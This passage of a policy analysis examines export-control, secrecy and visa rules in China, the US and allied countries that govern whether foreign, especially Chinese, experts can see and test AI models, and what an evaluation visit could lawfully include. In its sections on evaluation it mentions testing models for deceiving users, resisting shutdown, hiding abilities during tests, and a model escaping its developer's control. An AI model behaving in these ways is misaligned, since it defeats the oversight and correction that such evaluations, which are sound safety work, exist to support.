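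Until the list is final, the host's duties under the catalogue are lighter. The host probably doesn't have to register the visit, because showing her the model doesn't transfer ownership, license it for use abroad or change who controls the company. The host would have to register before licensing her institute to use the weights in London.

### Secrets, data and travel

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers secrets in science and technology, and officials can classify work that a private company does for the government. An organization needs official approval before it gives state secrets to a foreign partner. A model that a lab developed for the military is therefore a very poor candidate for foreign evaluation.

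The data rules apply to any training sets, user records or logs the evaluator might see. Under rules from 2022, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. Chinese regulators also treat letting someone abroad consult data stored in China as sending it abroad. Opening a file from London can therefore count as sending it abroad even if reading it in Beijing did not, so a host has good reason to close an evaluator's account when she leaves. According to Mondaq, only some industries have detailed rules for identifying important data, with carmaking the furthest ahead, so an AI laboratory may not know whether its own data qualifies.

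The government also restricts travel by people who know the technology. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. These limits could keep a laboratory's best-informed staff from making return visits abroad, but they don't prevent the laboratory from hosting foreign guests in China.

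### The Manus case

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. According to ChinaTalk, a security review headed by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then led to the deal's reversal.

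The case shows that Beijing can still control a company's technology after the company moves its headquarters abroad. It is weaker evidence of how the technology rules work, because the authorities used their power to review investments, not the catalogue. ChinaTalk thinks the new registration rules fill that gap, since they cover changes that put the owner of Chinese technology under foreign control. If the list is finalized, Beijing could use export controls to require a license for a similar deal.

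Although neither review was about showing technology to a visitor, a Chinese AI company now has reason to consult the ministry before showing its code to a potential foreign buyer. Such buyers usually inspect a company's technology before making an offer.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

The Commerce Ministry says the new controls will keep AI safe and under human control. It is particularly worried that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, defense or government systems. It describes the revision as routine, consistent with international practice and not aimed at any country.

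The state newspaper Global Times makes a more economic argument in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*. It complains that American investment restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to leave China, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

Outside analysts mostly emphasize competition and bargaining power. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura says in the Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that the proposal is "more than routine maintenance" because it targets industries where China has a growing advantage. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler describes the list as a tool for managing how much China exports and to whom. In ChinaTalk's view, the entries on leading models, chips and clusters are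 meant mainly to protect intellectual property, while those on training data and cyberattacks are meant mainly to protect the state.

The text best supports ChinaTalk's reading. The ministry's safety argument explains a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code. It explains less well why a model's worldwide popularity should help determine whether it needs a license, or why a company could get automatic approval to publish the same weights for everyone. Those provisions make more sense if Beijing wants Chinese open models to spread while it keeps track of private deals.

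## Do US allies restrict disclosure to foreigners on their own soil?

US allies differ widely on this. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor is usually not an export, and the main exceptions concern weapons. Japan's rules depend on where visitors live and whom they answer to, while Australia's depend on citizenship and permanent residency, much as US rules do. An American company with an office in any of these places must also follow US law there.

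### The European Union

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 controls dual-use items that leave the EU. Its definition of "export", reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, covers sending items out through customs and transmitting software or technology abroad electronically. It therefore covers describing a listed chip design over the phone to someone in Shanghai, but not describing it in person to a foreign national in Paris.

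The definition of an export also covers making technology available electronically to people outside the EU. If a Chinese evaluator with an account on a Paris laboratory's server opens a file of listed source code from Shanghai, that involves an export, but reading the file in Paris does not. A visitor who carries listed items home in her luggage can be the exporter herself. A laboratory therefore has a legal reason to have foreign experts visit in person and to make sure they leave without copies.

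A separate rule can apply to technical assistance given during the visit itself, including instruction, advice, training and help with testing. It covers assistance to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" in the EU, so it depends on residence. It could apply to a French citizen who lives in Shanghai and is visiting Paris, but not to a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin.

Even then, the host needs authorization only if the help relates to an item on the EU's control list and the authorities have told the host that the item may have a prohibited use. The main prohibited uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles that can deliver them, and military production in a country under an arms embargo. If the host knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorization. The rule exempts public information, basic scientific research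 and help for residents of certain partner countries.

This rule would rarely affect a visit to an AI laboratory. Explaining how to train a general-purpose model usually doesn't count as help with a listed item, so the EU-wide rule wouldn't apply even if the visitor wanted to use the model for a weapon. Member states can, however, extend the rule to unlisted items.

It is also debatable whether the military condition covers China. The regulation recognizes arms embargoes imposed by certain formal decisions of the EU, the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 declaration by European leaders. The condition also concerns making military equipment, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that helps intelligence officers analyze documents.

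National rules matter more once a visitor takes something home. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 member states, and Belgium in part, require authorization to export an unlisted item if the exporter merely has grounds to suspect a prohibited use. Germany, France and the Netherlands do not. A laboratory in Stockholm that suspects a visitor of working on missiles would need authorization before sending her home with unpublished code, while one in Paris would have to notify the authorities only if it knew she was working on them.

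These rules may change. The European Commission (2026) began an overall evaluation of the regulation in June, and a public consultation closed on October 15, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* says that the country "does not have what is termed 'deemed exports'". A recipient's nationality doesn't determine whether export controls apply, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner is not an export if the transfer takes place solely in the UK. A British engineer may therefore explain a listed chip design to a Chinese visitor in London without an export license. It would be harder to argue that the transfer took place solely in the UK if the engineer gave the visitor the design files just before the visitor flew home.

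The exception is for weapons of mass destruction. Article 10 of the UK government's *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) forbids unlicensed transfers of software or technology within the UK, but only if the person transferring it knows that someone intends it for such weapons, or the government has warned that it may be. The person must also know, or the government must have said, that it may be used abroad. The recipient's nationality is irrelevant, so the article could forbid one British citizen from briefing another.

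The article applies only if a person knows of a weapons use or has received an official warning, but the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* tells people to contact the authorities even if they only suspect one. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. Public information is exempt. A general conversation about what a product can do is not a transfer of technology, though explaining its detailed technical specifications may be.

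This matters for safety tests that draw dangerous answers out of a model. An evaluator who only wants to measure the risk has no weapons purpose in the ordinary sense, but the legal definition also includes detecting and identifying such weapons. Read literally, it might cover a foreign evaluator who plans to use a model's answer to improve a nerve-agent detector in their own country.

British law is stricter than American law about manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers. The UK government says controlled research isn't public until it is published, so sending it abroad for review requires a license, even if the author intends to publish it. British law exempts basic scientific research, but only if the work has no specific practical aim, which excludes much of what an AI company does.

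Nationality matters much more in the UK's immigration rules. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects before they start work. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence and computer science among those subjects and exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore but not China.

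A Chinese academic can enter Britain on an ordinary visitor visa for a month of AI research at a university, but needs a clearance called an ATAS certificate before starting. According to the UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, an application takes at least 30 working days, with no fast track. The scheme covers only employers licensed to sponsor students, and few AI companies are likely to have that licence. A Chinese expert could therefore need clearance to do research at a university but not to tour a private laboratory.

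### Japan

Japan has a deemed-export rule based mainly on residence. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a resident needs a license to transfer listed technology to a non-resident, even inside Japan. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) says such transfers can happen during tours of research facilities or through handouts and spoken explanations. METI counts computer programs as technical data and, unlike the US, does not distinguish between source code and object code.

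A foreigner becomes a resident by working at an office in Japan or by staying for six months. A Chinese engineer hired by a Tokyo company is a resident as soon as she starts work there, but a Chinese expert who visits for a week is not. A Japanese citizen who has moved to Beijing for work is a non-resident, even during a short trip back to Japan. METI assigns non-residents to the country where they have their home or main office, so it treats a Chinese citizen who works at an institute in Singapore as a recipient in Singapore.

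This left a gap, because a company could freely share technology with a resident who was working for a foreign government. METI closed part of it with a clarification that took effect on May 1, 2022. Sharing listed technology with a resident now requires a license if the resident falls into one of three categories:

- people whose contract, usually for employment, puts them under the direction of a foreign government, company or university
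- people who receive, or have been promised, at least a quarter of their annual income from a foreign government
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request

Japanese citizens can also fall into these categories. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance* (2021) gives the examples of a professor who also works for a foreign university and a student on a foreign government's scholarship. The first category doesn't apply if the parties agree that the Japanese employer's instructions take priority, or if a person works for both a Japanese company and a foreign company in the same group. An engineer employed by both an American AI company and its Japanese subsidiary would therefore normally be exempt.

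METI also says that a person must have received an actual instruction or request to fall in the third category. A general legal duty to help a foreign state's intelligence services isn't enough, so Japan doesn't put every Chinese resident in this category just because Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work.

The rules require little checking. An employer can ask new staff to declare whether they fall into the first two categories and to report any later change. It doesn't have to verify their answers. For people it doesn't employ, it normally needs to look only for clear signs that they do in the contract and similar documents. It must also act if METI warns it about someone. A person secretly working for a foreign government could lie, and the employer would not be at fault if it had followed the procedure.

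Still, the clarification covers ties that a passport doesn't show. The American test would treat a Canadian on a Chinese government salary as Canadian, unless another rule, such as the Entity List, applied. Violations in Japan can lead to up to ten years in prison and fines of up to 30 million yen for a person or 1 billion yen for an organization. The fines can be higher if the technology is very valuable.

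### Australia

Australia's rule is the closest to the American one. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 took effect in September 2024, and the government began enforcing its three new offenses in March 2025. The first, in section 10A, is supplying listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) gives the example of a supervisor who shows a foreign doctoral student controlled blueprints for a hypersonic vehicle. The supervisor needs no permit if the blueprints are already public.

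Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*, as amended, defines a foreign person as anyone other than an Australian citizen, a permanent resident or an Australian organization. "Supply" includes giving someone access to technology. A laboratory that gives a foreign visitor the password to a folder of listed source code might therefore commit the offense even if the visitor never opens the folder, whereas US rules do not treat unused access as a release.

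The act exempts citizens and permanent residents of the United Kingdom and the United States. This is part of what the Australian Department of Defence calls a "licence-free environment", in which most military and dual-use technology can move among the three countries without permits. For supplies within Australia, the act also exempts citizens and permanent residents of countries on a Foreign Country List, which doesn't include China. People with certain security clearances from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US are exempt as well. Ministers can exclude particular items from these exemptions.

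As the act is worded, a Chinese citizen with a US green card would be exempt. So would someone with both Chinese and British citizenship, because the exemption doesn't depend on which citizenship is more recent, though regulations can add conditions.

Australia's exclusion for fundamental research covers more technology than the American one, because it includes technology produced "for the purposes of" such research as well as in the course of it. But unlike the American exclusion, it does not cover software. An Australian university could discuss the findings of an open research project with a Chinese visitor and still need a permit to show him the project's code, if the code was listed and unpublished.

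The second offense, in section 10B, covers passing on military and more sensitive dual-use items after they have left Australia, much like a US reexport control. The third, in section 10C, covers help with military items outside Australia. An offense under section 10A or 10B can lead to ten years in prison.

### Do the allies' lists cover AI models?

None of these four systems appears to list general-purpose AI models. All four draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that many governments are unsure how to apply the Arrangement's definitions of software and technology to AI, and that some interpret them more strictly than others. The same model could therefore need a license in one allied country but not in another.

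Recent additions to the control lists have mostly concerned hardware. Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar list since 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Several EU states therefore made their own lists, and the EU added some of the blocked items in 2025. In December 2025 the UK moved its matching national controls into its main dual-use list. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), the controls cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors.

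The EU updated its list again on November 20, 2026. *Check your material master*, a summary by the software company AEB, mentions new entries for chipmaking equipment, electronic components and some information-security libraries, but none for AI models. A member state could still add a type of model to its own national list on public-security or human-rights grounds. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states could then require authorization for the same item.

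The table compares the rules for disclosure inside each place.

| | What triggers the control | Does nationality matter? | Does residence matter? | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Help with a listed item that may have a prohibited use | No | Yes, the recipient must live outside the EU | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Transferring non-public software or technology for weapons of mass destruction | Not in export law, but it does under ATAS | No | Yes |
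| Japan | Transferring listed technology to a non-resident or to a resident under foreign influence | It doesn't decide the matter | Yes | Not for listed technology |
| Australia | Giving a foreign person access to listed technology | Yes | Yes, if permanent | Not under section 10A |

### One visitor in London and Tokyo

Suppose an American AI company has written a program that directs attacks on test computers. Its unpublished source code falls under ECCN 4D004, and the company has lawfully sent copies to its offices in London and Tokyo. A Chinese citizen who lives in Beijing visits each office for a day, and an engineer takes him through the code on a screen. Assume that Japan also lists the code, that no license exception applies, and that nobody intends to use the code for a weapon.

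In London, the company needs no British license to show the visitor the American code. It does need a license from BIS, because showing him the code there is a deemed reexport to China. In Tokyo, it needs the BIS license and must also get one from METI because the visitor is a non-resident.

If the engineer shows him ordinary training code instead, the company usually won't need a license in either city, because the code is EAR99 and the allied lists don't cover it. But if he is visiting on behalf of an organization on the US Entity List, the company may need a BIS license in both cities.

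Now suppose the company hires him in Tokyo. He becomes a resident under Japanese law when he starts work, so the company can show him the attack code without a METI license unless he falls into one of the three categories. US law still treats him as Chinese until he gains permanent residency or citizenship elsewhere, so until then the company needs a BIS license or has to qualify for one of the EAR's exemptions for permanent and regular employees.

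A British laboratory that showed him its own code would usually need to consider only British law. The EAR could also apply if the code included controlled American software, generally when that software made up more than 25 percent of the code's value.

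## What could Chinese experts see and test at an American lab?

Under the export law of December 2026, a Chinese academic could see and test most of what an American AI laboratory works on. The main exceptions are attack tools, some chip know-how and model answers that would help someone build a weapon. A researcher from a company on the US Entity List could get only published work, test scores and probably the use of a model. In practice, a laboratory would share much less than the law allows. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models even from British government testers.

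### Three visitors

Suppose a laboratory in California invites three AI safety researchers, all Chinese citizens, for three days. The academic has a visitor's visa and teaches at a university that is on no US restricted-party list. The company researcher also has a visitor's visa but works for a Beijing AI company whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR. The green card holder works for an American university and represents nobody else. Assume that Commerce has sent the laboratory no special letter and that none of the three has ties to a military or intelligence service.

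According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), Americans may sell goods to a listed company's employee while he is in the United States, but releasing technology or source code to him may require a license. Listed companies can rarely use license exceptions, and BIS usually reviews their applications with a presumption of denial, so the company researcher would almost never see an item that requires a license.

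The academic has more freedom only because his university is unlisted. BIS applies a listed university's restrictions to its staff but not its students, because it doesn't consider a student an "integral part of the university". A doctoral student at a listed university could therefore see unpublished code that his professor could not, though BIS tells companies to check such students with extra care.

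BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to the green card holder, so she needs no license for any part of the visit unless she plans to take controlled material abroad. The exception is classified nuclear-weapon data, which even a US citizen can't see without a clearance.

### What would each step release?

The visit opens with a talk on results that the laboratory has already published. All three may attend, because published information is outside the EAR. The risk is in the questions afterwards. If the speaker explains why an unpublished training run failed, she releases technology. The academic may usually hear it without a license, but the company researcher may not. The EAR also exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions", so she can still say in general terms what a system does. The laboratory can lower the risk by publishing the slides beforehand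 and having her decline questions that go beyond them.

Next, the visitors question a model that the laboratory already sells to the public. They receive answers but no weights or code, so this is probably not an export, although Commerce took the opposite view in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. If using the model isn't an export, it doesn't matter who employs the company researcher. The laboratory should leave the usual safeguards on, record the session and limit the number of questions, so that nobody can collect enough answers to train a competing model.

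An unreleased model with fewer safeguards is riskier, mainly because of the answers it might give. Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. If the academic tests whether this version lies about its mistakes, he probably receives nothing that needs a license, but if he asks it how to make a dangerous pathogen easier to spread, the answer may contain know-how that the laboratory can't lawfully give him.

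This model raises a further problem for the company researcher, because his license requirement also covers EAR99 technology. If he asks how to train models more efficiently and the answer contains a good unpublished method, the laboratory may have released technology to a listed company. The laboratory can't rule this out by trying the same questions beforehand, because a model can give a different answer each time. It would be safer for the laboratory to show him recorded answers that its staff have checked.

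Then an engineer opens the source code that runs the tests. Showing it on a screen is a release if the visitors can read it. The academic needs no license for ordinary test code, which is EAR99, but he needs one for attack tools on the control list unless an exception applies. The company researcher needs a license for all of it. The laboratory can solve most of the problem by publishing the ordinary code before the visit, which takes that code out of the EAR for everyone. If the code isn't ready to publish, the laboratory may be able to use the exclusion for manuscripts awaiting publication, which also covers algorithms and datasets that a laboratory submits to researchers doing fundamental research. This could cover a joint paper with the academic, but not a private preview of code that the laboratory intends to keep private.

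Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and researchers study them to see how it reaches an answer. From a chart showing that some pattern of activations appears when the model lies, a visitor learns about its behavior but very little about how to build it. He would learn more from the raw numbers. If the model has 100 layers that each produce 16,000 numbers for every token, a full record of a 10,000-token conversation contains 100 × 16,000 × 10,000 = 16 billion numbers. From the shape of that file alone, he could work out how many layers the model has and how wide they are, which developers often keep secret. Raw activations are therefore probably EAR99 technology, which the company researcher couldn't receive without a license, although BIS has never said so.

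Giving the academic a copy of the weights would release far more. The control list usually wouldn't prevent this, but the laboratory can protect itself by letting visitors run approved experiments on the weights without being able to download them.

Under BIS's reasoning on brief looks, walking past the servers does not by itself release technology. The lab should still cover labels and wiring diagrams and collect phones at the door. It should also tell engineers to keep their explanations general, because details of how they keep the machines running may be EAR99 technology, which the lab would need a license to share with the company researcher.

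The visit ends with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. All three can see the scores. The academic may need a BIS license to see some of the answers or an expert's corrections. The State Department would normally refuse to let him see any that count as military technical data.

The table leaves out the green card holder because she needs no license for any of the steps.

| Step | Academic | Company researcher | How certain? | Safer version |
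|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on published results | No license | No license | Very | Publish the slides and refuse questions beyond them |
| Public model | Probably no license | Probably no license | Fairly, without a letter from Commerce | Keep safeguards on and limit the number of questions |
| Unreleased model, harmless subjects | Probably no license | Probably no license, unless an answer contains unpublished technology | Less, because answers vary | Show recorded answers that staff have checked |
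| Unreleased model, weapons or hacking | License if an answer is controlled | License if an answer contains unpublished technology | Depends on each answer | Have cleared US staff run the tests |
| Unpublished evaluation code | Usually no license, except for attack tools | License | Very | Publish the ordinary code first |
| Raw activations | Usually no license | Probably a license | Not very | Show charts and summaries |
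| Copy of the weights | Usually no license | License | Fairly, without a letter from Commerce | Keep the weights on the laboratory's servers |
| Server hall | No license | No license | Fairly | Hide labels and diagrams |
| Dangerous-capability scores | No license | No license | Fairly, except on nuclear weapons | Give totals without sample answers |
| Dangerous-capability answers | License if controlled | License if unpublished technology | Depends on each answer | Leave them out of the report |

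What the laboratory can share depends more on who visits than on which rooms they enter. If the whole group stays together, the restrictions on the company researcher apply to everything the engineers show or say. Without him, the laboratory could discuss most of its unpublished safety work with the other two. If it wants to include him, it can give him a separate program during the sessions on code and activations.

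The academic could in principle get a license, but Just Security notes that Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to those for citizens of US partner countries. It also says each application covers one person, whereas GAO reported in 2011 that an application could cover several. Before planning a visit, a laboratory that wants licenses for a whole delegation should ask BIS which is right.

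### How much testing would be left?

Outside evaluators get very different amounts of access, even from the same company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only ask questions and read the outputs. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further, and "white-box" access lets them examine its full internal workings. The paper combines depth of examination, information and time into three access levels.

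| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the unreleased model, earlier versions and a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Training topics, system prompt, how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also train it on the evaluators' own data and see the probability of each word it produces | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
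| AL3 | Also see and change its activations and set new training goals | Also details of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

If the laboratory allows only the safest steps (the talk, the public model, the server hall and the scores), the visitors' access falls below even AL1. In the paper's terms, they have no access before release, because they can use only the product any customer can buy. They could look for ways around its safeguards and check some of the laboratory's published results, but they couldn't find out what the next model can do, or whether the current one is unable to answer a dangerous question or has only learned to refuse it.

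If the lab also let visitors use the unreleased model under supervision on harmless subjects, they would have much of the model access that AL1 provides. The visitors could test whether the model deceives its users, resists being shut down, manipulates people or hides its abilities during a test. They could run all of these tests without asking about weapons. Export law therefore allows much more joint work on the risk of losing control of AI than on the risks of biological weapons or hacking.

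The information that comes with AL1 is harder to share with everyone. The laboratory could usually tell the academic how its filters work, since the explanation would be EAR99. The company researcher would be limited to published documents and facts that aren't technology, such as how often a filter catches a harmful request. He could run many of the same tests as the academic but would know less about what he was testing.

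Grey-box access can make it hard to distinguish using a model from disclosing its technology. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see the probability of each word may be able to work out the width of a model's layers. With white-box access, they may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who uses this access to find a dangerous behavior receives little technology, while one who uses it to copy the design may receive a great deal, and the laboratory can't always tell which is happening during the session.

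Charnock and colleagues nonetheless think that companies could offer AL2 today, using controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other safeguards. Their argument is convincing for professional evaluators who depend on developers' trust, but weaker for an employee of a Chinese competitor, because an American company would struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement against that person in Beijing.

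The experts would be short of time even if export law were not a problem. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and three days is 15 percent of that. Some professional evaluators get little more time. Apollo Research, a testing organization, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses.

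The laboratory could make better use of a short visit by asking the visitors to send their tests a month ahead. American staff could run the tests, including those that need activations, on the unreleased model and give the visitors the scores when they arrive. This would transfer very little technology, but the visitors would have to trust the staff to run the tests honestly and on the right model. They could check part of the work by choosing some of the harmless tests at random and watching the staff repeat them.

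### By video link, in Singapore or in Beijing

A remote session is legally simpler in one respect, because BIS's 2014 advice on cloud services was about users abroad, such as an evaluator in Beijing who questions a model in California. It is riskier for anything beyond questioning the model. If an engineer shares a screen showing unpublished source code, she makes an actual export to China, not a deemed export.

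That difference removes some of the protections that visitors have in the United States. Neither the exemption for deemed exports of AI-chip technology nor the exclusion for compiled programs would apply. The green card holder would lose her advantage, because sending technology to her in Beijing is an export to China whatever her immigration status. The laboratory also can't see who else is in the room or whether someone is recording.

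The rules are mostly the same if the meeting is in Singapore. If the laboratory's Singapore office shows US source code to the academic, that is a deemed reexport to China, so the office could show ordinary test code but not attack tools. Bringing the material to Singapore is also an export from the United States. The laboratory could avoid much of that by keeping the model on its American servers and having the visitors use it remotely from Singapore.

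Joining from Singapore wouldn't help the company researcher, even at his employer's branch there. BIS says that the Entity List also restricts releases to a listed company's employees outside the United States, and it considers a branch part of the listed company. But BIS has not been entirely consistent, since ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes another answer in which BIS said that the license requirement did not generally cover a listed company's sales office in Malaysia before its September 2025 rule on subsidiaries. A careful laboratory would follow the stricter answer.

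Both countries' laws apply to a return visit to Beijing. If the ministry finalizes its October draft, Chinese law would probably let an American query an unreleased model at a terminal but not take its weights home without permission. American law lets the visitor listen freely, but she may need a license to explain some things, for example to describe her laboratory's unpublished test methods to a listed company, even though the methods are EAR99. She should also carry a laptop with none of the laboratory's code on it.

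American evaluators have less need to visit Chinese labs, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The evaluators can download these models, study their activations and retrain them, which gives them AL3 access to the model without anyone's permission. They would still lack the private details of how the developer trained it, and they would have to wait until the weights were public. Chinese evaluators can do the same with open American models, but not with the closed models that lead the field.

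### Visas and company policy

The academic needs a visa as well as any required export license, and having one doesn't guarantee the other. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, a consular officer can refuse a visa to anyone the officer reasonably believes is coming to break or evade export controls. A detailed invitation that says what the laboratory will and won't show should therefore help his application. The Chinese government can also stop the trip, and has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States.

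A lab's own rules will often be stricter than the government's. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned by entities in China, wherever those companies operate. The company researcher might therefore be unable to use a public model for his employer, even though export law probably allows it. Developers also limit access to their most capable models. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

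Government requests fall between law and company policy. A developer can refuse a request without breaking the EAR, but after the June order to Anthropic it would have to consider how the government might respond. Recent British experience shows how much such requests can matter.

### What happened to allied testers

The June 2026 order applied to allied governments too. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, could no longer use the model. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

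Under Commerce's partial relaxation of June 26, a person's access depended on who employed them (Mayer Brown, 2026). This affected embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory but are employed by another organization. A British engineer employed by Anthropic could use Mythos 5 again, but a British evaluator employed by an outside testing group could do so only if that group was on the list of trusted partners, all of which were American according to Chatham House.

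Commerce lifted the order four days later, so embedded evaluators now follow the ordinary rules. A foreign evaluator can usually see unpublished code and use internal models, but a test of weapons knowledge may still need a license. Just Security recommends vetting employees according to risk. Laboratories would only check most employees' immigration status and whether they appear on restricted-party lists. They would also ask people who use unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests about their ties to foreign governments, and would vet those who could copy the weights most closely. Laboratories could vet embedded evaluators the same way, though they would have to agree with the evaluators' employers on who does the checking.

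The British institute soon lost access again, this time without an export order. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before the September 1 launch, the first time the company had left it out of such testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later told Parliament that no organization outside the United States had access to the model at release. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so American developers were not all following the same rule.

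Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

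The White House reversed the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the request, but Anthropic made that decision about three weeks before reports of the request and had not explained it. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

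Britain is one of America's closest allies and has a well-funded institute with standing agreements to test these models. If Britain can lose access for weeks, a Chinese delegation could easily have its visit cancelled the day before. A paper from the University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. Such a guarantee would matter even more for Chinese experts, because no American developer could credibly promise them access on its own.

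### Contacts between the United States and China

No joint test of an unreleased model by American and Chinese evaluators is publicly known. The nearest example is the US government's unilateral evaluation of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, for which the evaluators needed no help from the developer.

American and Chinese researchers meet to discuss AI safety. In April 2025, academics from both countries and staff from several American developers gathered in Singapore and helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The *Consensus* was public and recommended research for others to take up, so it raised few export-control problems. A joint evaluation would be much harder because its value depends on access to things that aren't public.

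Governments have moved more slowly. In July 2026, Chatham House saw "promising signs of future intergovernmental talks" but thought that competition between the two countries made agreement on safety difficult. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered in September to act as an "honest broker" and called for a single set of global standards. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

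### Would such visits help safety or leak capability?

The best argument for these visits is that each country has reason to doubt what the other's developers say about their models. If an American company reports that its new model doesn't resist shutdown, Chinese officials may suspect it of hiding bad results. They can learn more from a Chinese expert who has run the test than from any published report. Outside evaluators can also find dangers that the company missed, because they bring methods its staff may not have tried.

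Chatham House argues that restricting foreign testers weakens the evidence and trusted relationships that governments would need in a shared crisis. Its examples concern friendly governments, so they don't prove that a Chinese visit is worth the risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control could cause damage in both China and the United States, and officials would find it easier to respond if some of their experts had already worked together.

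The first argument against such access is that evaluators can learn sensitive information just by doing their job properly. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who test models for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators may also learn how to defeat a model's safeguards. A Chinese researcher could remember both kinds of information without copying any files.

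The software built around a model may be the most useful thing for visitors to learn about. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and wrote its own software to direct it. It could get the model without visiting a lab, which weakens the case for barring foreigners from public products. But the software made a large difference, so a lab should be very careful about showing visitors how it gets the most out of its own model in a hacking test.

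*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) argues that the answer depends on the subject. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. It suggests that research on verification (ways to check that others are keeping their commitments) and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

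By that standard, the academic's visit looks reasonable if he tests for deception and resistance to shutdown and takes home only the scores. A test of how well a model designs pathogens looks much worse, because its most informative results are also the most dangerous. The two countries could agree on how to run such a test and report the score, then each test its own models privately.

Critics of visits should also consider the access that American laboratories already give researchers educated in China. Just Security cites an estimate that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. Many of them spend years on work that a visitor would see for an afternoon. The comparison isn't exact, since an employer can vet and supervise its staff and a visitor goes home to a rival. Even so, a ban on visits would do little to protect secrets if the laboratory didn't also control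 what its own employees can copy.

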